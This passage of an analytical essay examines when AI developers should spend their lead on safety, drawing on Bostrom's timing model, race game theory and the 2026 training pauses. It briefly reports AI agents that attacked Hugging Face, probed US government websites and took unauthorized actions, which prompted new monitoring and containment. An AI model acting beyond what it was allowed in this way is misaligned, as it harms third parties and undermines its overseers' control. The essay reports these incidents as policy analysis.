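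The example of A and B left out the harm of waiting, which we can also estimate from Bostrom's death rate. About 2.5 percent of the people now alive die in each year of waiting, so the expected value for people now alive shrinks by 2.5 percent a year. (This ignores the ordinary life they enjoy in the meantime, which is short compared with 1,400 years.) If A's unilateral delay lasts one year, it is an improvement only when *u* exceeds 0.94, up from 0.8. If the same safety gain takes two years, the threshold is 1.09, so the delay is not an improvement even when B's world is as good as A's. At *u* = 0.5, the coordinated delay can last about 2.7 years before its advantage disappears.

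Some of the ways Bostrom thinks a pause could go wrong involve rivals. Work may move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states. An exemption for national security could shift AI work from civilian to military projects, with less oversight and a greater danger of coups. Parties to a treaty might cheat through secret programs. Other dangers have little to do with who leads. A pause could come too early and discredit later ones, or become a permanent ban. Algorithms and chips might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends.

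He compares three kinds of pause:

- A frontrunner uses up some of its own lead. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up.
- A government imposes a moratorium. This can last longer, but brings more danger of bureaucracy, militarization and an overlong halt.
- Countries agree on a prohibition. With good verification and no military exemptions, this avoids some of the dangers of a national moratorium. But a tightly enforced ban might never end, and the enforcement system could become oppressive. A loosely enforced one would leave AI development to the least cooperative states.

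He thinks a limited deal might still be possible if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced as they approached dangerous capabilities. Both sides would pause large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that their biggest data centers were idle.

His preference for the frontrunner's pause fits the expected-value model if the pause is shorter than the frontrunner's lead. The leader then gains safety without giving up first place, so only *s* changes. But no developer knows exactly how far ahead it is, and the more of its supposed lead it uses up, the more likely it is to fall behind by mistake. In the example, A's delay lowered its chance of being first by 20 percentage points. At *u* = 0.5, a shorter delay that reduced that chance by 5 points would have been worthwhile if it brought even half the safety gain.

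Some readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised problems that concern the leader's conduct, though they didn't frame them that way. One pointed out that everyone gets the longer life in the calculation, although elites or the leading countries might keep the treatments for themselves. If only about 3,000 billionaires lived to 1,400, average life expectancy would hardly change. Another argued that inescapable servitude would be worse than death, and that everyone else could end up in it if powerful people align AI to themselves. In the expected-value model, these outcomes correspond to low or negative values of *v*. If a leader's *v* is negative, its success makes the future worse, so improving its *s* does harm.

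### How future people change the answer

Bostrom's results depend on leaving out people who don't exist yet. An impersonal view also counts these future people, who could vastly outnumber everyone alive today if humanity survives. On that view, extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of eight billion people.

Philosophers disagree about whether to count future lives this way, and *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* sets out the intuitions on each side. Future lives could contain everything that makes present lives valuable, such as joy, knowledge and love. But declining to create someone who would have had a good life leaves nobody who exists worse off, so it looks like a victimless crime.

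A purely impersonal view favors a much longer wait, because it gives ordinary deaths in the meantime little weight compared with humanity's whole future. The main danger in waiting is then that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose the chance of that is 0.1 percent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the risk from launching starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's rule is after eight months, when the risk is about 19 percent. Replacing the death rate in that rule with the 0.1 percent figure extends the wait to about 29 years, when the risk is below 1 percent.

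Bostrom's earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), similarly found that even very long delays can be best on an impersonal view if they lower the risk of extinction. But waiting could also raise that risk. Bostrom cites Aschenbrenner's 2020 argument that the world may be passing through a "time of perils", when it can build doomsday technologies but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. If so, faster growth could shorten the dangerous period and improve the odds of long-run survival.

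Even a partial shift toward the impersonal view can change the result. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the waiting times for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. With the same 20 percent initial risk, falling by 10 percent a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, which most people alive would presumably consider a modest sacrifice. By Bostrom's formula, the risk at launch would be about 6 percent instead of 19.

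How much the leader's identity matters also depends on one's moral view. If only existing people count, and what they mainly gain is a longer life, then a repressive state that shared its medicine could do nearly as well as a democracy. *u* would be fairly close to 1, although oppression would still lower the quality of those long lives. Losing the lead therefore does less harm on this view, but waiting does more. On an impersonal view, waiting does little harm, but a leader with lasting control could determine how people live for thousands of generations, so *u* could be far from 1 in either direction. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, therefore have strong reasons both to want more time and to worry about who gets ahead during it. They can readily support a long coordinated delay, but their view of a unilateral one depends on how bad they think the rival's future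 would be and whether the rival's control would last.

### Objections and Bostrom's replies

Most critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* attack its moral starting point. The commenter habryka argued that the paper's conclusion follows almost automatically from its assumptions. If humanity should gamble heavily on immortality for the present generation, and only AI can provide it, then humanity should gamble on AI. Any earlier generation could have reasoned the same way and risked everything on a slim chance of living forever.

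Bostrom replied that the person-affecting stance could be part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to study the parts separately, but that he wasn't endorsing it as correct overall. He added that governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally, as their heavy borrowing suggests. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. That seems right, and the recalculation with a 10 percent sacrifice shows how much depends on the difference. A supporter of Bostrom's approach made the opposite complaint about longtermism: if potential future people count fully, everyone alive today counts for almost nothing.

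Jan Kulveit objected that the models don't capture what existing people want. He said people may want their children to have happy lives, want the world to continue, or want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that caring about one's children favors a later launch, but said that caring about one's parents favors an earlier one, and that the two may roughly cancel out. He conceded that a preference for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he hasn't done.

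The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the limits Bostrom places on his conclusions a "deniability clause", since Bostrom chose to publish this analysis now and leave the impersonal one for later. He also objects that the paper never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Kulveit had made a related complaint, that a planner rather than the patient seemed to be deciding on the surgery. Bostrom answered that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the decision whoever makes it, and that the actual decision process probably won't be very legitimate anyway. If he is right, the leader's character matters even more, because people will have to rely on it without having been asked for their consent.

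Another commenter compared the go/no-go model with a policy of killing 97 percent of humanity to give the rest very long lives, since both have the same effect on average life expectancy. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He also thought that killing people by lottery might differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers were the same.

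Several readers asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. Ordinary medicine might slow aging, perhaps with the help of weaker AI, and some people hope to preserve their brains for later revival. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify waiting longer. When he models death rates falling to the level he expects after superintelligence, the best pauses become longer, but not dramatically unless people discount the future very little. He doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is, but he says that research on aging has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for brain preservation.

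This gap in the paper also matters for the choice between leaders. If existing medicine or limited AI can save many of the people who would otherwise die during a delay, C shrinks, and the decision to delay unilaterally depends mainly on whether the added safety is worth the chance of a different winner.

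## When does a developer spend its lead on safety?

Bostrom's frontrunner can pause for as long as its lead lasts and still finish first, but it might not choose to, since its rivals would keep working during the pause. Several researchers have studied this choice using game theory, the study of how each side acts when its best move depends on the other's.

### A race in which safety costs speed

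Most of this work builds on a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and four things matter:

- **Capability** is how good a team is at building AI. Chance sets it, and the team can't change it.
- **Safety** is a level that each team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). It is also the probability that the team's AI works without causing a disaster.
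- **Score** is capability minus safety. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- **Enmity** (*e*) is how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. At enmity 0, it doesn't care who wins. At enmity 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by *d* and chooses a safety level *s*. The follower then has two options:

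1. It can let the leader win. The leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, so the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*).
2. It can undercut the leader. Since it starts *d* behind, its own safety has to be just below *s* − *d*. It then wins, and can expect about *s* − *d*.

Undercutting pays if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore raise its safety as far as *d*/*e*, but no further. Its safety is the smaller of 1 and lead divided by enmity, which is the formula in *Racing to the Precipice*. With a lead of 0.2, it gives these results:

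| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

The model measures both leads and precautions in units of the time that full precautions would take. If they would take ten months, a lead of 0.2 is two months. At enmity 0.4, the leader spends five months on precautions and the follower spends three. The leader therefore spends its whole two-month lead on safety, plus the three months that the follower is also willing to spend.

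The formula describes teams that begin with full precautions and cut them step by step until neither gains by cutting more. If the follower took no precautions from the start, the leader could take precautions of only 0.2 without falling behind, at any level of enmity. So low enmity makes a safe race possible but doesn't guarantee one.

### How a delay can make the leader less safe

In this model, anything that shrinks the lead makes the leader less careful. At enmity 0.4, halving the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the leader's safety from 0.5 to 0.25. If the teams are level, safety is zero at any enmity above zero.

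The effect of a delay on safety depends on how the leader uses the time. A month of safety work is one of the five months it would have spent on precautions anyway. If it loses a month for some other reason, such as a halt that leaves its researchers idle, then at enmity 0.4 it reduces its precautions by two and a half months, because the follower is now closer and has more to gain by cutting corners.

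A delay that binds both teams doesn't change the lead. A binding safety standard is better still, because it limits how much safety the follower can give up to catch up. If neither team may go below a safety level of 0.7, a leader with a lead of 0.2 can raise its safety to 0.9 before the follower can overtake it by being less safe. This holds even at enmity 1, where the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.2.

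### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less. The table applies their formulas to teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. Each figure is the chance of a disaster, averaged over close and lopsided races.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
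|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity and fewer rivals reduce the danger. More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they don't even know their own capability. A team has a reason to gamble if it learns that it is weak or that a rival is just ahead. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, which weakens it as an argument against the disclosure that verified slowdowns need.

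### Adding luck

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption. In its model, two states race, and the one with the higher score is more likely, but not certain, to win. A parameter called decisiveness determines how much a higher score helps. When decisiveness is zero, each state has a 50 percent chance of winning. At 10, a state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 88 percent of the time. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

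Luck weakens the link between lead and safety. Take two states that know each other's capabilities, with enmity 1 and decisiveness 10. If they are equally capable, solving the model gives each a safety of 0.2, compared with zero in the earlier model. If one state has a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety of about 0.29, while the follower drops to about 0.15 and still wins about a third of the time. The lead therefore reduces the overall chance of disaster only from 80 percent to 76 percent, compared with a drop from 100 percent to 80 percent in the earlier model.

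Luck also changes the result about information. States that learn about each other may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless small leads are highly decisive. They mention Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Overestimating a rival's progress can cause a race that accurate information would have prevented.

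The case for developers revealing their progress to each other therefore depends on how decisive AI races are. If research compounds as strongly as some of the 2026 evidence suggests, small leads could be very decisive, and disclosure without an agreement to slow down might make things worse.

Another result is that a race is more dangerous the more the eventual loser affects the chance of disaster, because each side's precautions protect both and each is tempted to leave the effort to the other. When a careless follower can also cause a catastrophe, the leader gains less safety by using its lead to take precautions.

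### Followers who gamble

In the models so far, teams choose their precautions once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that decide in every period whether to use a dangerous technology now or wait until they understand it better. Each state's knowledge grows randomly, so the follower may catch up. A state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker one that it understands better. Once a state has fully mastered the technology, its use of it can no longer cause a disaster.

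Here a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A follower that is far behind but still has some chance of winning may use a technology it barely understands, because it would lose if it waited. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace. Runners who are neck and neck don't want to risk being caught cheating, and those who are hopelessly behind give up, so the danger comes from a runner who can win only by cheating.

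This happens when enmity is high and the follower's technology is fairly effective. Otherwise the follower waits until it has caught up, and the race becomes more dangerous when it does. So the effect of spending a lead depends on where the follower starts. Letting a follower with no chance of winning get close enough to compete raises the risk, while letting a hostile and capable one catch up can lower it. A follower six to twelve months behind in AI could be in either position. *Safety Not Guaranteed* warns against using the result as a reason to manage the gap between great powers, because reducing enmity never makes the race more dangerous and may work better.

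In the same model, safety research can backfire. In one example with low enmity, while one state is behind, both hold off on using the most powerful version if its risk of disaster is above about 20 percent. Below about 17 percent, both use it immediately. Cutting the risk from 21 percent to 16 percent therefore makes each attempt safer but a disaster more likely overall. Larger reductions do help, and at high enmity smaller ones are enough, because the states were going to take the risk anyway.

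A leader can also give away part of its lead. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the follower stays away from one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer if both sides gain by keeping it. But when the prize for being first is large, it works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A leader that waits until its lead is nearly gone may have too little left to trade.

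### Six months out of two years

In an early 2025 interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, he said, each would have rational grounds to keep advancing its AI, and the United States would have to fear both unsafe Chinese AI and Chinese domination. He saw "no options" in that situation. He wanted to widen the U.S. lead by limiting China's supply of chips.

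This fits the basic model's main claim, that a bigger lead allows more safety. But the model's leader spends its whole lead on safety, while Amodei wanted to spend a quarter. Holding some back makes sense when nobody knows exactly how long the lead is, or when the leader wants time to use its advantage after reaching AGI.

By November 2026, leads were much smaller. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A quarter of that lead over China is six weeks to three months.

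### The pauses of 2026

If the leading American companies are only months apart, the basic model predicts that they will skimp on safety. Yet two of them stopped some of their work in 2026.

OpenAI was first to announce a pause, on 18 August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Sam Altman said OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety. Days earlier, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

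Anthropic then disclosed that it had slowed down too. It had paused some training environments after its models took unauthorized actions, and used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen containment. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before leaving that work.

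In September OpenAI stopped training its latest models, announcing the pause hours after it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, with the internet blocked, according to *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026). OpenAI also shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (Moveable Feed, 2026) calls this one of the clearest recent cases of a company slowing down because it couldn't trust a model's behavior. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2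 Astra, in November.

These companies may have been more careful than the model predicts partly because the model's disasters hurt everyone equally, while a real incident hurts the company responsible most. Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that without a pause, even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman conceded that putting safety first would have drawbacks, but thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

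The pauses were also short compared with a lead of a few months, and the two companies slowed down at about the same time, so neither lost much ground to the other. Altman wanted to go further. At a staff meeting in September, he discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, although Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, expected agreement to be difficult.

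All of the summer's pauses followed incidents or alarming test results. According to Fortune (2026), a commentator widely thought to be an OpenAI researcher welcomed them as a possible success for the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, but hoped that next time companies would act before losing control of anything. The pauses are good evidence that a frontier developer will pause for days or weeks after a scare, but much weaker evidence that it would pause for months over a danger that hasn't yet caused one.

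Anthropic's decision in November to delay pre-training its next model is better evidence, because no incident prompted it. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company planned to wait six weeks, or longer if necessary, to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. He has also written that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, though a commercial lead isn't the same as a lead in capability. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when that would hurt the company.

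Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about how far the delay set Anthropic back. One wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training a set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably reveal it. A third said that OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it by a similar amount that autumn. If so, Anthropic lost little ground to OpenAI, and the lead it gave up was mostly over China.

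### Promises to pause alone

Companies' written policies increasingly tie their caution to what rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, say publicly what it is doing, and judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk. In August 2026, the company said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

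Anthropic went further than its rivals by promising to pause development when safety lagged behind. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, as Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026) reports. Under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's duty to delay depends on its position in the race. If it has a lead, it should delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it has used up the lead.

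This is close to what the leader does in *Racing to the Precipice* at enmity 1, where it spends its whole lead on safety and no more. The commenter RogerDearnaley defended such a position under StanislavKrym's post. Suppose things have about an 80 percent chance of going right if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and 60 percent if somebody else does. If Anthropic stops and the others don't, that chance falls by 20 points. The argument holds if both figures are right, but a company has a strong motive to believe in such a gap, and all its rivals can make the same argument about themselves.

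The conditional promise has two other weaknesses. Somebody has to measure the lead, and the company that would have to stop benefits from finding it short. And when several developers are tied, none has a duty to delay, although the basic model predicts the fewest precautions in that case. An unconditional promise avoids both problems in theory. But Anthropic dropped its own before it was seriously tested, which suggests that such promises tend not to last in a close race.

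These policies also didn't predict who would pause. In August OpenAI, which had made the weaker promise, stopped work, while Anthropic, which had the reputation for caution, argued that it didn't need to. Both now want a rule that binds everyone. Anthropic has called for a lawful and verifiable mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each threshold before going on. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the post argues that a company holding back alone can fall behind, and says that OpenAI's own pause hurt it competitively.

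### How much lead each measure uses

The table compares Lifland's delay estimates with Amodei's figure of a 6-to-12-month lead over China, assuming that Chinese developers continue at full speed.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Estimated delay | Share of the lead over China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pre-training | Anthropic | 2 to 3 days | About 1% |
| 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to improve its successors | Anthropic | About 2 weeks | 4 to 8% |
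| 60-to-90-day wait, required by law | All American frontier developers | About 2 months | 17 to 33% |

The first delay is in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, and the other two are in the full automation of AI research. Anthropic's most publicized sacrifice therefore probably reduces its lead very little, while its less noticed experiment with waiting periods could reduce it several times more if the experiment lasts. The experiment is also useful practice for a stricter rule.

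Waiting periods use up more of a developer's lead the longer they apply. By the time AI can do nearly all white-collar work, the waits required by law would have used up more than half of a six-month lead. Amodei's proposal would let a qualified agency lengthen the wait substantially, so the United States could use up its whole lead if China didn't also slow down. But the law would bind all American companies equally, so none of them would lose first place to a domestic rival by waiting.

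The United States has not yet used most of its lead, measured in time. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the country is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and the table supports their view.

### If safety takes many years

Lifland objects that reasonable precautions won't be enough, because making the risk very small takes many years, far longer than any present lead. He doesn't think researchers are a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even allowing for the companies' "nebulous" plans to have AI speed up the work.

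How many years it takes depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk from launching superintelligence today is 20 percent, and call 1 percent very small. (Both figures are only for illustration.)

| Yearly fall in risk | Time to get from 20% to 1% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 28 years |
| 50% | 4.3 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |

A one-year lead would be long enough only if safety work removed 95 percent of the risk in that year. Neither Lifland nor Amodei estimates how fast safety work reduces risk, and Amodei says only that the right choices can make the risks very small. Progress is most likely to be fast in the case Bostrom described, where researchers have AGI to study and to help them. But that help is only as good as their ability to check it, and a developer in a close race will be tempted to use the same AI to build its successor instead. The work therefore seems more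 likely to take the many years Lifland describes than a few months, though there is little evidence for either.

Even a short lead could be worth using for safety work. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 percent and halves with each year of that work, six months would reduce it to about 14 percent, which is a large improvement. But a developer with only a six-month lead would then have to launch with a 14 percent risk or let its rival go first, unless it had used those months to negotiate a longer delay for both.

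## Does a careful leader make its rivals more careful?

A developer whose lead is too short for its own safety work might still lower the risk by making its rivals more careful. Amodei calls this a race to the top. In his November essay, he says a company can show that responsible practices are possible, then use "market-like forces" to get the rest of the industry to adopt them. He denies that the term means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

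In the expected-value model, rushing would raise Anthropic's chance of being first (*p*). A race to the top would raise other developers' chances of avoiding catastrophe (*s*), so it would help even if one of them reached AGI first.

### How the influence should work

The most direct way for a leader to make its rivals more careful is to publish its safety techniques. Anthropic built classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic (2026), some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. A company that copies the technique can skip much of the research, but it still has to run the classifiers and deal with customers whose harmless requests they block.

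A careful leader may also influence its rivals through recruits. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what attracts people. Recruits also have to trust that the practice will last. Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy that removed its promise to pause even if its rivals did not, and defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). One commenter there objected that people had relied on the promise when making career decisions. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in such claims, but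 had seen few specifics.

Amodei says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Customers do push companies to fix faults they can see. The essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* describes a chief executive who promised fixes on a Sunday after users complained. But customers can't see most of the dangers that a delay is meant to address. For example, the attack on Hugging Face came from agents still in development, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even expert tests of the finished model couldn't have caught the problem.

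Customers may also reward a company's restraint without making its rivals more careful. Anthropic's app went to the top of Apple's download charts after the company refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. But the industry as a whole was moving toward military work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

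The last channel is law, because once several companies follow a practice, legislators can more easily require it of the rest. Karnofsky says this was one of the original goals of company safety policies, and Anthropic thinks the principles behind its own policy helped shape early AI laws in California, New York and Europe.

### What it would mean for a delay

Amodei admits a tension in the strategy, because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that is behind, but less powerfully.

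If he is right, a careful leader that slows down alone loses influence as well as its lead. In the example of A and B, B would then become less careful, which would make it harder to justify A slowing down alone.

But rivals can also copy a slowdown, and if B did, the delay would be easier to justify. So even for someone who believes in the race to the top, whether a careful leader should slow down depends on whether rivals respond more to the leader's rank or to its example.

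### The spread of safety policies

The best-known case is the frontier safety policy, a document in which a developer describes which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what protections it will need if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. The company says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies "within a few months", and counts this as a success for the race to the top. By December 2025 twelve companies had such policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that many of these companies modeled theirs on Anthropic's.

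But OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have adopted the idea without Anthropic's example, though perhaps not as quickly. The idea came from METR, and Karnofsky helped METR develop and pitch it in 2023.

Governments then took up the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. The 2024 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that only three of the sixteen had detailed policies before the summit. The other nine policies on METR's 2025 list came afterwards. *Don't rely on a race to the top* cites the 17 months between Anthropic's policy and Meta's as proof that the race isn't very fast. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai). Both still had no policy when the Future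 of Life Institute graded them in July 2026.

The most recent changes may owe more to law. The institute found that five companies published or updated fuller policies as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Imitation explains the first two companies to follow Anthropic well, and public commitments and regulation explain most of the rest. Anthropic may still deserve some credit for the later policies, because governments could point to a working example when they asked companies for more.

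A policy can also spread in name without much of its content. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent.

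That gap is evidence against a strong race to the top, particularly because it is widest in governance, where copying should be easiest. A company could score 75 percent on governance by combining its peers' best practices, but the median score is 20 percent. For example, Anthropic has a named officer responsible for its policy, as banks and nuclear operators have long had, but no other company scored above 25 percent on that criterion. Anthropic isn't always the company to copy. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as the frontier had the best score.

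Even if every company copied the best of its peers, their policies would meet only 54 percent of the standard overall, and 39 percent on analyzing risks. Going further requires somebody to improve on the best current policies. These scores measure what companies have written down, so actual practice could be better or worse.

### Risk reports and embedded evaluators

In February 2026 Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report assesses the overall risk from Anthropic's models, including some that only its staff use, and explains why the company decided to continue. Williams and Freund wrote soon afterwards that no other frontier company explained such decisions in a structured way. They hoped others would follow, but noted that companies are already expected to report broadly similar information under California's law and Europe's code of practice.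 If risk reports become common, regulation could explain the change at least as well as Anthropic's example.

Embedded evaluators are a better test, because Altman matched Amodei's promise within a day. Safety policies took months to reach even the first followers.

Imitation explains the timing of Altman's promise, but the idea was already gaining support. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The Hugging Face attack then gave every developer a reason to let outsiders see more. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to them.

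The two companies have carried out their promises differently. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and access to internal tools, but kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months with "scoped rules of access", according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo is allowed to describe the limits of its work publicly, which should help outsiders judge how useful the access is.

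Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but finds that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. In September, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had recommended continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter, and the agreements fall short of that too. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. So Anthropic's example may have prompted Altman's pledge within a day, but government pressure may have had more influence on what OpenAI did two months later.

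### Weaker commitments spread too

Companies that copy one another's precautions may also copy the exceptions. METR's original proposal for safety policies allowed a developer to continue despite unsafe conditions if others were rushing ahead and it had exhausted other ways of stopping them. Anthropic's first policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency". Its second, in October 2024, extended the exception to cases where another developer was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added its own version in April 2025. Later that year, Google DeepMind began to allow comparisons with competitors' risks when deciding whether to release a model.

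Stelling and colleagues explain why such clauses could weaken standards across the industry. If each company measures its risk against its competitors', one company that lowers its safeguards raises the baseline risk for everyone else. Each company can truthfully claim to add little risk, even as the total rises.

Anthropic's 2026 policy also has a clause that works in the opposite direction. If the company has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards are more effective, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund want other companies to adopt this clause. Doing so would turn the race to the top from a hope into a written commitment, but the cost condition excludes the expensive safeguards that companies are most tempted to skip.

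By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause even if their rivals didn't. Williams and Freund had worried that others would use Anthropic's change in February as an excuse. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already loosened their policies by then, so Anthropic's decision can't explain those earlier changes. Growing competitive pressure could also have led all four companies to weaken their promises without imitating one another.

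Karnofsky doesn't see the change as a retreat. He argues that getting responsible companies to slow down on their own was never a core goal of safety policies, and that rigid commitments can push a company toward expensive measures that do little for safety. He also credits Anthropic's policy with making its models more resistant to misuse. That is a real benefit, but it shows only that a policy can make the company that wrote it more careful, not that it has the same effect on rivals.

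### What the scorecards show

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index allows a rough comparison over time. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public information and a survey. The scale runs from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table combines that edition with the *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* and the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* for the seven companies that appear in all three.

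| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
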